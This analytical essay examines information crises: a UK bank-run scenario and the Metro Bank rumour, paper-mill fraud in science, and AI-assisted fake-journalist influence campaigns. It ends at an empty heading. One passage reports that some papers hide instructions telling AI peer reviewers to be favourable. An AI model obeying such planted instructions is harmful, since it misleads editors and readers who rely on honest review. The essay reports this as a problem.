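Four themes came up repeatedly. Modern technology makes it easier for adversaries and blunderers to interfere with decisions. People have so much information to attend to that they miss essential messages. Insular communities that reject unwelcome information form quickly and last. Recommendation algorithms and text-generating systems make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

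The report warns against treating these as separate problems, each with its own narrow fix, because a solution to one can make another worse. One of its own suggestions, that governments might fine news organisations that skip a minimum of fact-checking, could have this effect. A national broadcaster could afford to comply, but a local paper with two reporters might drop difficult stories or close, leaving its readers to get their news from a neighbourhood chat group. The fine would discourage publishing falsehoods, but there would then be fewer people paid to check them.

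### A bank run in five steps

Demos repeated the exercise in September 2025 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Turing Institute. They brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to develop four new scenarios, and published the results in January 2026. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack and a minority is blamed for it through deepfakes. In another, the legal system breaks down because digital records are corrupted and evidence can't be verified. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

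The fourth is a bank run, and Seger describes it in the most detail. Its steps involve failures at all four stages.

1. A hostile state spreads exaggerated but plausible reports about British banks over a long period, with help from trolls. Production fails, because some of the reporting about banks is now designed to mislead.
2. Small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light, and the campaign presents them as evidence of a cover-up. People stop believing official reassurances. Assessment fails, although the thefts themselves are genuine.
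3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, along with deepfakes of trusted financial figures. Distribution fails, because the rumour travels faster than any denial.
4. So many people try to move their money that the banks' digital systems buckle. Acquisition fails. The bank's records are accurate, but customers can't open them and nobody answers the phone.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as proof of collapse. Assessment fails again, because people read the remedy as a symptom.

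The fourth step changes the kind of problem the government faces. Until then, a fact-checker could truthfully say that customers can get their money. Once the apps stop working, that is no longer true, partly because of the rumour itself.

Seger supports each step with real-world evidence. For instance, only 43% of Britons think the government is trustworthy, and a deepfake of the consumer-finance broadcaster Martin Lewis persuaded one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. This evidence shows that each step is possible, but not that one would lead to the next. Seger's example of several steps happening together involves a London bank.

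### Metro Bank, May 2019

Metro Bank was already in trouble before false rumours about it spread. In January 2019 it announced that it had misclassified hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of commercial property and buy-to-let loans, and so held less capital against them than regulators required. Its shares fell by almost 40% in a day. By May they had dropped from about £22 to £5.33, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019), and two regulators were investigating.

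Then a WhatsApp message told anyone with an account or a safe deposit box at the bank to empty it. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire* reports that the story grew to include claims that the bank would not open on Monday 13 May and that customers would lose any valuables they hadn't collected by then. Bank Innovation's *A WhatsApp rumor challenges a challenger bank* (2019) reports that the messages circulated in a chat group linked to an ethnic community in west London. Over the weekend, queues formed at several branches there.

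The bank denied the rumours on social media, but it could not see what people were saying in the WhatsApp chats where they had started. Messages there are encrypted, so even WhatsApp cannot read them. Business Insider India's *A false rumor on WhatsApp started a run on a London bank* (2019) quotes a customer service representative at the bank who said that people had "made a mountain out of a molehill". Another employee said that, according to the police, robbers had mugged some customers who were carrying home jewellery they had just collected from the bank.

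The bank survived. Its shares closed at a record low of 475p on the Monday and regained 7.7% the next morning, according to City AM's *Metro Bank shares rebound from all-time lows after Whatsapp rumours quashed*. Business Insider India thought most of Monday's fall was a coincidence, because investors already had doubts about the bank's plan to raise £350 million. That Friday the bank confirmed it had raised £375 million, and a regulator said its capital and liquidity were adequate.

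The episode resembles the workshop scenario in one important way, because the rumour gained credibility from a true story about the accounts, but it is a weak precedent for a national crash. The Financial Times' *Metro panic shows need for more proactive regulation* (2019) reported only "a few dozen customers" and called comparisons with Northern Rock, the British bank that suffered a run in 2007, irresponsible. Northern Rock had depended on volatile debt markets for most of its funding. Many of Metro's worried customers had come for their safe deposit boxes, and emptying those doesn't reduce a bank's cash. There is also no sign that a hostile state was involved. The employee who mentioned the muggings believed that the rumour began around Slough, west of London, and whoever wrote the first message may well have believed it.

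### Why people run from a sound bank

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a bank run does not require many people to believe something false. A simplified version of their model explains why.

Suppose 100 customers have each deposited £1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps £20,000 in cash and has lent out the other £80,000. Its borrowers will repay £100,000 next year, but if the bank has to sell those loans today, buyers will pay only £40,000 for them. Anyone who withdraws today gets £1,000, first come, first served, until the money runs out. Anyone who waits a year gets £1,100, or an equal share of what is left if the bank can't pay that much. On an ordinary day ten customers need their money, and the bank can pay everybody in full.

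If more than 20 customers withdraw, the cash runs out and the bank has to sell loans. For every £1,000 it raises this way, it loses £2,500 in repayments that it would have received next year, and the customers who waited bear the loss.

| Customers who withdraw today | Each of them receives | Each customer who waits receives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,000 | £1,100 |
| 30 | £1,000 | £1,071 |
| 40 | £1,000 | £833 |
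| 50 | £1,000 | £500 |
| 60 | £1,000 | nothing |
| 100 | £1,000 for the first 60, nothing for the rest | (nobody waits) |

Waiting is the better choice if no more than 33 other customers withdraw. If 34 do, the customers who wait get about £985 each and would have done better to withdraw.

Now take a customer who has read the accounts and knows that the loans are good. She thinks that either the usual ten customers will withdraw today or all 99 of the others will. If it is only the ten, waiting earns her an extra £100. If it is everybody, waiting leaves her with nothing, while joining the queue gives her a 60% chance of £1,000, which is worth £600 on average. Writing q for the probability of a full run, she should withdraw if

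600q > 100(1 − q), that is, if q > 1/7.

So a 15% chance that everyone else will panic is enough to make a calm, well-informed customer withdraw her money. If enough customers reason as she does, the bank fails. Sending her a correction would not help, because she never believed the rumour. The denial has to become common knowledge, so that she can be confident that the other customers also disbelieve the rumour and expect everyone else to leave their money in the bank.

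The same logic applies to crowds. In 2022, Seger described a 2017 panic at Oxford Circus in London, when two men shouting on an Underground platform set off a stampede among Christmas shoppers and false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter. Someone who knew there had been no shots would still have had good reason to get out of the crowd's way.

The usual remedy for bank runs changes the payoffs. If the state guarantees every customer's £1,000, the last column of the table never falls below that amount, and nobody gains by running. In 2019 the British scheme protected up to £85,000 per customer at each bank. It did not cover the contents of safe deposit boxes, though Which? explained that these should stay under the customer's control even if a bank failed. That gap may be one reason the rumour about forfeited boxes worked so well. It also suggests that an attacker working on a larger scale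 would have to discredit the guarantee as well as the bank, as the alleged cover-up in the second step of the workshop scenario would do.

### Seven places to intervene

The experts added possible interventions to their maps and found seven areas that mattered in all four scenarios. The table shows where each area fits in the five numbered steps of the bank run.

| Area | Where it could interrupt the run | Main weakness |
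|---|---|---|
| Local and regional news | 1 and 3: a reporter can check whether a branch is paying out | Needs a paper that people still read |
| Media and information literacy | 1 to 3: fewer people believe or forward the rumour | Doesn't help those who run because others do |
| Content and data provenance | 3: viewers can confirm that a regulator's statement is genuine | Most rumours are plain text |
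| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | 2 and 4: fewer thefts, and apps that cope with a surge | Expensive, and never complete |
| AI risk management | 3: convincing deepfakes become harder to make | Attackers can use tools from elsewhere |
| Crisis protocols for platforms | 3: platforms promote official statements quickly | Encrypted chats are out of reach |
| Government and regulatory preparedness | 4 and 5: the Treasury has support and an explanation ready | Depends on people trusting officials |

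Seger's report calls these areas the most promising in terms of efficiency. A map can show that an intervention touches many parts of a crisis, but a workshop can't establish efficiency because it doesn't measure effect or cost. The bank-run model gives some reason to rank infrastructure and government preparedness first, because they can keep the rumour from coming true and can reassure even customers who only fear that others will withdraw their money. At Metro Bank, where the rumour was a text message in a private chat, provenance and rules about deepfakes would have done almost nothing. A trusted local reporter, or a member of the chat group who walked past the branch and found it open, might have helped a good deal.

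The timing of official advice also matters. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people consider opening a second bank account in case a cyberattack or an outage locks them out of the first. This is sensible advice in a quiet month and would soften the fourth step, but if a minister gave it on the afternoon of a run, many people would hear it as an instruction to move their money. Governments therefore need to settle what they will say before a crisis begins. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that in February 2026 CETaS urged ministers to prepare a response strategy specifically for AI-enabled disinformation after events such as terror attacks.

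### The threshold argument

Demos opened its follow-up report of August 2026 by claiming that Britain's information environment is becoming more vulnerable. In a 2023 paper, written before she worked on the Demos scenarios, Seger makes a case for action that would hold even if that claim were false. She argues that epistemic security deserves priority because the level of it that a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces is rising. If this threshold rises while the actual level stays the same, a society that used to cope will start to fail.

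In the model, the bank run becomes self-sustaining at the 34th withdrawal. A branch serving five customers an hour takes almost seven hours to get there, so a denial that needs two hours to reach everyone arrives in time. If an app handles five withdrawals a minute, the run reaches that point in about seven minutes, and the same denial comes too late. The time available may shrink further. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond.

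The threshold can also fall. Deposit insurance lets a country tolerate more rumours about its banks, and a vaccine that works after one dose requires less public coordination than a year of restrictions. Whether the threshold is rising overall depends on whether dangers are growing faster than protections like these, which could be argued either way.

The argument is hard to test because epistemic security has several components, and nobody has agreed on how to add them up. CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a summary of the conference where Seger presented the paper, lists three: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive recipients are to the difference between good and bad information. A country could improve on one and decline on another. In her 2022 article, Seger thought that access to good information was better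 than ever but that recipients were struggling.

Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they infer the threshold from the crises that a society handles badly, because every failure will then seem to confirm that the threshold has risen. For a set of comparable emergencies over several decades, they would need to measure separately how long accurate information took to reach most of the affected people and be believed, and how long those people had before they needed to act. If Seger's argument is right, the time available to act has shrunk while the time needed to inform people has stayed roughly the same. If both have shrunk together, or if warning times have lengthened because forecasting has improved, the argument is wrong for that kind of emergency. Bank runs would be a good place to start, since banks log every withdrawal to the second.

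One of the conference organisers, Trond Arne Undheim, went further than Seger's abstract and called epistemic security a "fix all" that would make humanity more resilient to any disaster. That is too strong, because a well-informed public still needs hospital beds in a pandemic, and the customer in the model was as well informed as anyone could be.

### What a scenario can establish

Seger writes that similar exercises "have previously been predictive", anticipating failures of communication during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots of 2024. Whether they predicted the COVID-19 failures depends on when they took place. The report on the earlier workshops came out in October 2020, well into the pandemic. But *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a piece about the new Demos report in the newsletter distillations/constellations, dates the scenario work to 2018.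 According to the newsletter, one scenario was a pandemic with speculation about its origin, a great deal of disinformation and extra pressure on health services. If the date is right, the participants did describe something important before it happened.

It is unclear how much credit the workshops deserve for anticipating later events. Health planners had expected a pandemic for years, and rumours about the origin of a disease are very old. With six broad scenarios and no deadlines, some resemblance to later events was likely. The exercise assigned no probabilities, so nobody can say whether its predictions were better than a well-read civil servant's. A forecast such as "a 10% chance that a false rumour closes a British bank before 2030" would be less vivid, but people could score it.

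Detail makes this problem worse. Each of the five steps in the bank run seems plausible, so a reader may feel that the whole story is plausible too. But if the first step had an even chance of happening, and each later step had an even chance of following the one before, the full sequence would have a probability of about 3%. Seger suggests that the crash has not happened yet only because the right factors have not coincided, which may be true but could be said of any disaster that never happens. A better defence of the scenario is that a 3% chance of a national banking collapse would justify a lot of preparation, and that a run could start in many other ways.

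The choice of participants also matters, because people who study disinformation will tend to find it at the root of a crisis, while a banking supervisor might look first at how much cash the banks hold. Oliver (2026), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, reports on a similar mapping exercise about air quality, biosecurity and food security that tried to reduce this bias. The team selected 36 experts to make their ways of thinking as varied as possible. Over seven workshops they identified 39 chains of events that could damage people's health, along with 681 interventions and "watchpoints", which are signs people can monitor to see whether a risk is growing.

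Watchpoints would make the British scenarios easier to test. For the bank run, they might include the share of customers who know that the state guarantees their deposits, how many withdrawals the bank's app can process before it slows down, and how long a bank's denial takes to reach people who heard a rumour in a private chat. A bank could measure the first two this year and the third the next time a rumour starts.

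## Fraud in scientific publishing

In science, parts of the process that produces information have already failed, whereas the crisis workshops had to imagine such failures. Because journals keep their archives, investigators can trace a fabricated study to the advice that doctors read.

### From manuscript to medical advice

Suppose researchers finish a drug trial and submit a paper on it to a journal. An editor sends the paper to a few specialists for peer review. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal publishes it, and databases such as Scopus and Web of Science list it so that other researchers can find and cite it. Later, a team writing a systematic review collects all the trials on the same question and may combine their results in a meta-analysis to produce one overall estimate. A medical society then uses the review to write a guideline.

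At each step of publication, people rely on work they did not see. Reviewers can judge whether the methods suit the question, but they usually have to take the data on trust. *Addressing researcher fraud* quotes an earlier review of fraud cases, which concluded that scientists "do not expect their colleagues to falsify their data" and so do not look for signs of it. Many scientists used to think this trust was safe. *The Shifting ‘Self’ of Science’s Self-Governing Capacity* describes articles from the early 1980s in *Science* and *Nature* arguing that other laboratories would repeat any significant experiment and so eventually expose a fraud. Replication gives little protection against fraud in papers so minor that nobody repeats the experiments.

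### How the trade works

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces poor or fabricated papers and sells them, often by selling places on the author list. Brokers get the papers into journals, sometimes with the help of an editor. In a "hijacked" journal, fraudsters have taken over the whole editorial process.

Much of this trade happens in public. The dataset *BuyTheBy (2026)* contains 18,710 paper-mill advertisements with 51,812 prices. In one advertisement, for a paper about predicting what people buy on social networks, the seller promises acceptance within 45 to 60 days and allows six authors per title. For *Opening Pandora's box*, Pirelli (2026) collected offers for more than 4,000 titles or topics from social media and looked for them in the conference proceedings of IEEE, an engineering society. Pirelli found 2,062 matching papers from 366 conferences. At the worst affected conference,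 almost a quarter of the papers matched an offer. Papers with exactly six authors were unusually common among the matches.

Paper mills also supply citations. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 33,000 articles in cancer journals, in which the suspect papers had many citations but few readers.

### Looking for networks

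*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of the trade. It combines 47,387 retraction records with comments from PubPeer, a site where readers report problems in published papers. It also lists 32,786 suspected paper mill products, drawn from the collections of specialists who look for text and images that recur in supposedly unrelated papers. Some of these papers contain "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which arise when software disguises copied text by swapping in synonyms.

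PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, which let researchers test whether some editors accepted more bad papers than chance would explain. The journal had retracted 702 of its 276,956 articles, or about one in 400. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 articles would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of having five or more retracted. The researchers made similar comparisons for 18,329 editors, allowing for differences between years and for the few editors in such a large group who would look suspicious by chance. They flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments, with some overlap. Their full list of 45 suspicious editors also included some whose own papers went unusually often to flagged colleagues. These 45 made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones.

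Some of that concentration comes from the method, because many of the editors were flagged for their retractions. A journal that suspects one editor will also recheck that editor's other papers. The pattern of who edited whose papers is better evidence of collusion. One group of editors in four countries, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own papers to one another, and PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. The team could not tell whether a commercial paper mill was involved or the editors were only doing favours for friends.

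The team also mapped 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images and found that linked articles tended to come out in the same years and with the same publishers. A paper mill would leave this pattern if it illustrated a batch of articles from one stock of images and placed them through one channel. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles.

The team also tracked ARDA, an Indian business that lists journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, which was supposed to be about HIV care, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list that Scopus indexed, Scopus later dropped a third, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed, but ARDA replaced those it lost.

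### How fast fraud is growing

Richardson and colleagues estimated how long the annual number of each type of paper takes to double. The last column of the table shows how much each number would grow over six years at those rates.

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific articles | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
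| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Suspected mill products | 1.5 years | 16 times |

The last row counts only papers that people have noticed, so it depends on how hard they look. If specialists recognised 2% of mill papers six years ago and recognise 16% now, a sixteenfold rise in the number they find would mean the true number had only doubled. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been widespread and that investigators may only now be detecting it.

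Other evidence suggests that better detection isn't the whole explanation. According to Lagidze's *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research* (2026), the share of cancer papers with signs of coming from a paper mill rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to nearly one in six in 2022. These signs aren't proof, but the low early figure suggests that honest papers seldom showed them, at least then. Richardson and colleagues found similar correction rates, between 1.5% and 2.5%, across six areas of RNA biology, so readers were probably checking all six about equally. Yet the retraction rate was around 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR and peaked at about 4% in two other areas.

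Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, suspects that paper mills prefer subjects where they can fill in a template. The template "molecule X promotes cancer Y" yields 2,000 different papers from 50 molecules and 40 cancers.

### Vitamin K and hip fractures

*An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) traced how fraudulent trials affected medical advice. The trials came from a research group in Japan led by Yoshihiro Sato, with no indication that a paper mill was involved. One trial reported hip fractures in 15 of 100 untreated women with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 2 of 100 who took vitamin K with vitamin D and calcium.

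A 2006 meta-analysis on vitamin K and fractures included three of the Sato group's trials. It reported an odds ratio of 0.23 for hip fractures, meaning that the odds of a fracture were 77% lower with the treatment. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.12 to 0.47. Since 1 would mean no effect, this looked like strong evidence of a large benefit. The three trials had mostly made the estimate look more certain. Without them, the odds ratio was similar, at 0.30, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 1.74, a range that includes both a huge benefit and considerable harm.

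The reviewers had noticed that these three trials were unusual. They published the calculation without them and were cautious in their conclusions. But the 2011 Japanese osteoporosis guideline said that vitamin K prevents fractures, citing only the meta-analysis and leaving out the reviewers' caution. Journals began retracting the group's trials in 2016, and the reviewers corrected their meta-analysis in 2018, twelve years after publishing it.

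Avenell and colleagues found 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials that cited at least one of 12 trials from the group, and judged that 13 of these would probably have different findings without those trials. By 2018, only the vitamin K reviewers appeared to have reassessed their work. The affected documents included American guidance on preventing fractures. The investigators did not count patients, so their study doesn't show how many people took an ineffective treatment as a result.

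In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 1,330 retracted trials across medicine, at least 172 of them from paper mills. They also found 847 systematic reviews that had used retracted trials in their calculations. When they reran 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Both stayed the same in about four fifths, so one bad trial often makes little difference, especially when the meta-analysis includes many others.

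Xu and colleagues also identified 157 guideline documents that drew on the most seriously affected reviews. The recommendations in these documents are not necessarily wrong, because a guideline may cite a review without using the affected result. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 papers with an author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a scheme for selling authorship. Patents, guidelines and policy documents now cite papers from the network, but here too, a citation does not show that a document relied on a bad result.

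### Invented references and AI reviewers

AI makes fake papers cheaper to produce. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing each additional one is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. But AI-written prose is a poor sign of fraud, because honest researchers also use AI to write up real experiments.

References are easier to check, since anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to search almost 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. NZ Optics' *Fake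 citations abound in medical literature* notes that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing is consistent with AI causing the rise but doesn't prove it.

The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, fewer than two per paper. Many of the authors probably blundered by asking a chatbot for a supporting source and not looking it up. Their own results may be sound, but an invented reference gives readers no evidence for the claim it is meant to support. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the rate was 57% higher in review articles, which guideline writers often use, and publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Editors make the same mistake. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page also describes an editorial, co-written by the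 editors of a journal on higher education, in which at least nine of 31 references were wrong or did not exist.

Some reviewers also use AI, and Retraction Watch keeps a list of papers and peer reviews that show evidence of ChatGPT's writing. It has also found published papers containing instructions to AI reviewers to be favourable. These instructions have no effect on human readers, so authors who add them must expect some reviewers to use a chatbot. If many reviewers used the same model, a journal that asked for three opinions might in effect get only one.

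AI can also help to catch fraud, but a detector's usefulness depends on how common fraud is. Some publishers told investigators that up to one in seven submissions probably came from paper mills. Suppose a tool catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest papers. If one submission in seven is fake, about a quarter of the papers it flags will be honest. If only one in 100 is fake, about five sixths will be. A journal can use the tool to decide which papers to examine first, but rejecting papers because of a flag alone would be unfair.

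### What a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid part of this problem, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. An author can write the proof in a formal language and give it to a program called a proof assistant, which checks that every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. For example, an author can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and adding them to get 2(m + n). If the author wrote 2mn instead, the program would reject the line, regardless of the author's reputation. Readers still have to trust the program and check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

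No program can check the vitamin K trial in this way. The claim that 15 of 100 women broke a hip is internally consistent, and nothing in the paper shows whether the women existed. Software can catch only impossible numbers, which a careful forger will avoid. For example, if 20 people each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong.

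Verified proofs do not keep fraud out of mathematics, because a proof assistant can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth publishing or deserves its citations. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics (2025)* describes citation rings, light peer review and templated articles. Mathematicians publish and cite less than researchers in many other fields, so a few people who agree to cite one another can distort rankings and careers.

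### Retraction, data checks and incentives

Retraction, the main remedy for a bad paper, is slow and often doesn't happen. Richardson and colleagues estimate that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill products. The trials that Xu and colleagues studied took a median of 21 months from publication to retraction, and a quarter took more than seven years. People also keep using papers after retraction. Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites research showing that more than 94% of citations made after a retraction in biomedicine do not mention it.

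Correction can be much faster when many people are watching, though few trials of vitamin K attract that much attention. A July 2021 meta-analysis of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19 relied heavily on a widely publicised preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), which was withdrawn soon afterwards for fraudulent data. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reports that the team behind the meta-analysis announced its retraction less than a month later.

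Checks before publication would avoid some of this delay. The audit team wants publishers to verify references automatically before peer review, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This would be inexpensive, but it would not catch a real reference that fails to support the claim. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, call for researchers to share their data. Investigators can check individual patient records for copied rows or impossible dates, so a forger has to invent a whole dataset rather than just a table. Privacy limits how much researchers can share, and AI may make convincing datasets easier to fake. Reviewers can also rerun their calculations without suspicious trials. The vitamin K team did this in 2006, which would have worked if the guideline's writers had taken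 notice.

None of these checks reduces the demand for fake papers. Richardson explains that demand with a game in which five players each have $10. Whatever they put into a shared pot grows by half, and they split it equally. If everyone contributes all their money, each makes a profit of $5. If one player keeps her $10, she makes a profit of $12 and the others make $2 each. Whatever the others do, she makes $7 more by keeping her money, so with a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $28 to deter her. The equivalent in science is collecting jobs and grants without doing real research.

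A simulation in *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* also suggests that punishment has to be very reliable. With the values its designers chose, funding for unethical researchers would dwindle only if the detection rate exceeded about 77%. More funding also reduced the pressure to publish, which made dubious work less advantageous. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but it is far above the quarter of suspected paper-mill papers that journals are likely to retract.

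### Whether "security" is the right word

Paper mills behave like adversaries. ARDA replaces the journals it loses, agents have tried to bribe editors, and fraudsters have taken over entire journals. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) calls the businesses criminal gangs and rejects the term "paper mill" because a fantasy novel inspired it, whereas the crime is real. Someone who thinks of fraud only as individual weakness will not look for a ring of editors who accept one another's papers. Richardson and colleagues recommend a safeguard familiar to security teams: different people should detect fraud, investigate it and impose penalties, and none of them should have a stake in the result. Publishers and universities now do much of this work themselves, although finding fraud can lose them money or damage their reputation.

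Unlike a propagandist, a paper mill doesn't need anyone to believe what it produces. It succeeds once the customer gets promoted, even if nobody reads the paper. The damage to medical evidence is a side effect. The customers are also hard to describe as enemies. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write theirs, or written papers for others. Where a practice is that common, a trainee may see it as an ordinary part of the job. Richardson and colleagues prefer to call it "defection", in the game-theory sense, because the term describes the behaviour as a rational response to incentives.

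The definition of epistemic security covers both views, since it includes unintended damage. The word "security" is more likely to mislead people when they choose remedies, because it draws attention to the sellers. ARDA's list of journals kept growing even as Scopus stopped indexing some of them, which suggests that policing the sellers achieves little while employers keep rewarding people for how many papers they publish. A hospital that promoted doctors for treating patients well, and stopped asking them for papers, would take customers away from the mills without having to catch anyone. This change would not have stopped Sato's group, whose trial data needed checking.

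## Fake reporters and planted web pages

Most people get their news from sources they already trust, such as a local paper, a favourite website or a chatbot. An adversary who can place material in one of those sources benefits from that trust without having to earn it. In one recent campaign, people in Iran invented journalists and sent articles under their names to real editors. In another, a Russian network published millions of web pages that hardly anyone visited, but some turned up in chatbots' answers.

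### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described the Iranian campaign, which the company named "Bogus Bylines". According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operators used seven invented, supposedly Western journalists to place almost 100 articles. The articles that OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, with more after war broke out between the United States and Iran. The operators posed as freelancers and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and e-mails to editors. Some of the seven also had biographies and social media profiles, so an editor who looked up the name would find what seemed to be a working writer.

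Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, recounts how the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida, came to run a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" about the consequences of the war. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with columns for years. PeaceVoice had not known who Hoskins was either. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Adlerstein seldom ran PeaceVoice's columns because his part of Florida is very Republican, but ran this one because he found it thoughtful and not a harsh attack on President Trump.

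Adlerstein did assess the column, and his judgement of its argument may have been sound. But he took the author's identity on trust, much as a peer reviewer does with data, because the supplier's good record made checking it seem unnecessary.

As Mina points out, these articles deceived readers about who was speaking, and their claims were not necessarily false. The label "fake news" therefore misses what was wrong with them. An argument about the cost of a war is equally strong whoever makes it, but readers reasonably use an author's identity as evidence. They would give less weight to an American's worries about American living costs if they knew that someone in Iran had written them. Agreement among seven writers also looks like seven separate judgements, although a single operation was behind them all.

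### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI could see, as editors could not, that the people behind the articles wrote their instructions mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Public information also pointed to Iran. X's transparency page showed that Hoskins's account had connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's page placed his account in Iran. OpenAI's image-checking tool also identified his portrait in the Florida paper as made with the company's own software.

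The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* uses a separate, Russia-linked case to argue that AI companies should publish such findings routinely, because they see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss. That seems right, although each company sees only what people do with its own products and would not see operators who ran a downloadable model on their own computers.

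Nobody has established how many people read the articles. One outlet that published some of them had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), but a page's followers don't necessarily read a particular column. The operators' social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. The number of outlets is also uncertain. Al-Monitor quotes OpenAI's figure of "roughly a dozen", while Syzov gives at least 20.

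OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at four on a six-point scale. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists* (2026) explains that the score reflects the operators' success in placing articles in established outlets. The score therefore measures distribution, so a campaign could receive a four without changing anyone's mind.

It is also unclear who was responsible. The newspaper's headline blames Iran, but OpenAI said only that the accounts came from Iran and that the work resembled that of a commercial firm selling influence for hire. It could not name the firm or its client. OpenAI also found that the operators used misleading methods to exaggerate their own effectiveness. If they were contractors, they had a reason to do so, because they needed to satisfy their client more than they needed to persuade readers.

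The harm to the outlets is easier to see. Middle East Monitor took down the articles it had published, of which there were at least 21. Daily Kos, an American political site where members can post without prior review, also took down the ones on its site. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, told reporters that members already accused one another of being bots just for disagreeing, and that the operation made this worse.

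### Checking who the author is

Editors can check writers' identities, and a short video call would have been hard for Hoskins to pass. But checking takes time at a paper that serves a county of about 15,000 people, and AI can increasingly imitate faces and voices. Requiring every author to publish under a verified public name would also silence some of the people best placed to write about Iran. Mina describes other Iran-related operations, reported by the AI company Anthropic, in which security-linked operators tried to unmask anonymous social media users. In one case, someone gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude about 8,400 posts by an Iranian activist and had it imitate him in private conversations. An editor can protect such writers by confirming who they are without printing their names.

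Identity checks would have failed altogether against the Russian operation that OpenAI described in the same report. Its operators set up a "Social Research Center" in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing who was behind it. An editor who phoned one of them would have reached a real person who worked there. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

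None of this required AI. OpenAI wrote that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and it compared the seven journalists to "Alice Donovan", whom a Russian campaign invented in 2017. AI reduced the labour of writing, so one person with weak English can now send fluent articles to many editors, but each editor still has to check authors one at a time.

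### A news network with hardly any readers

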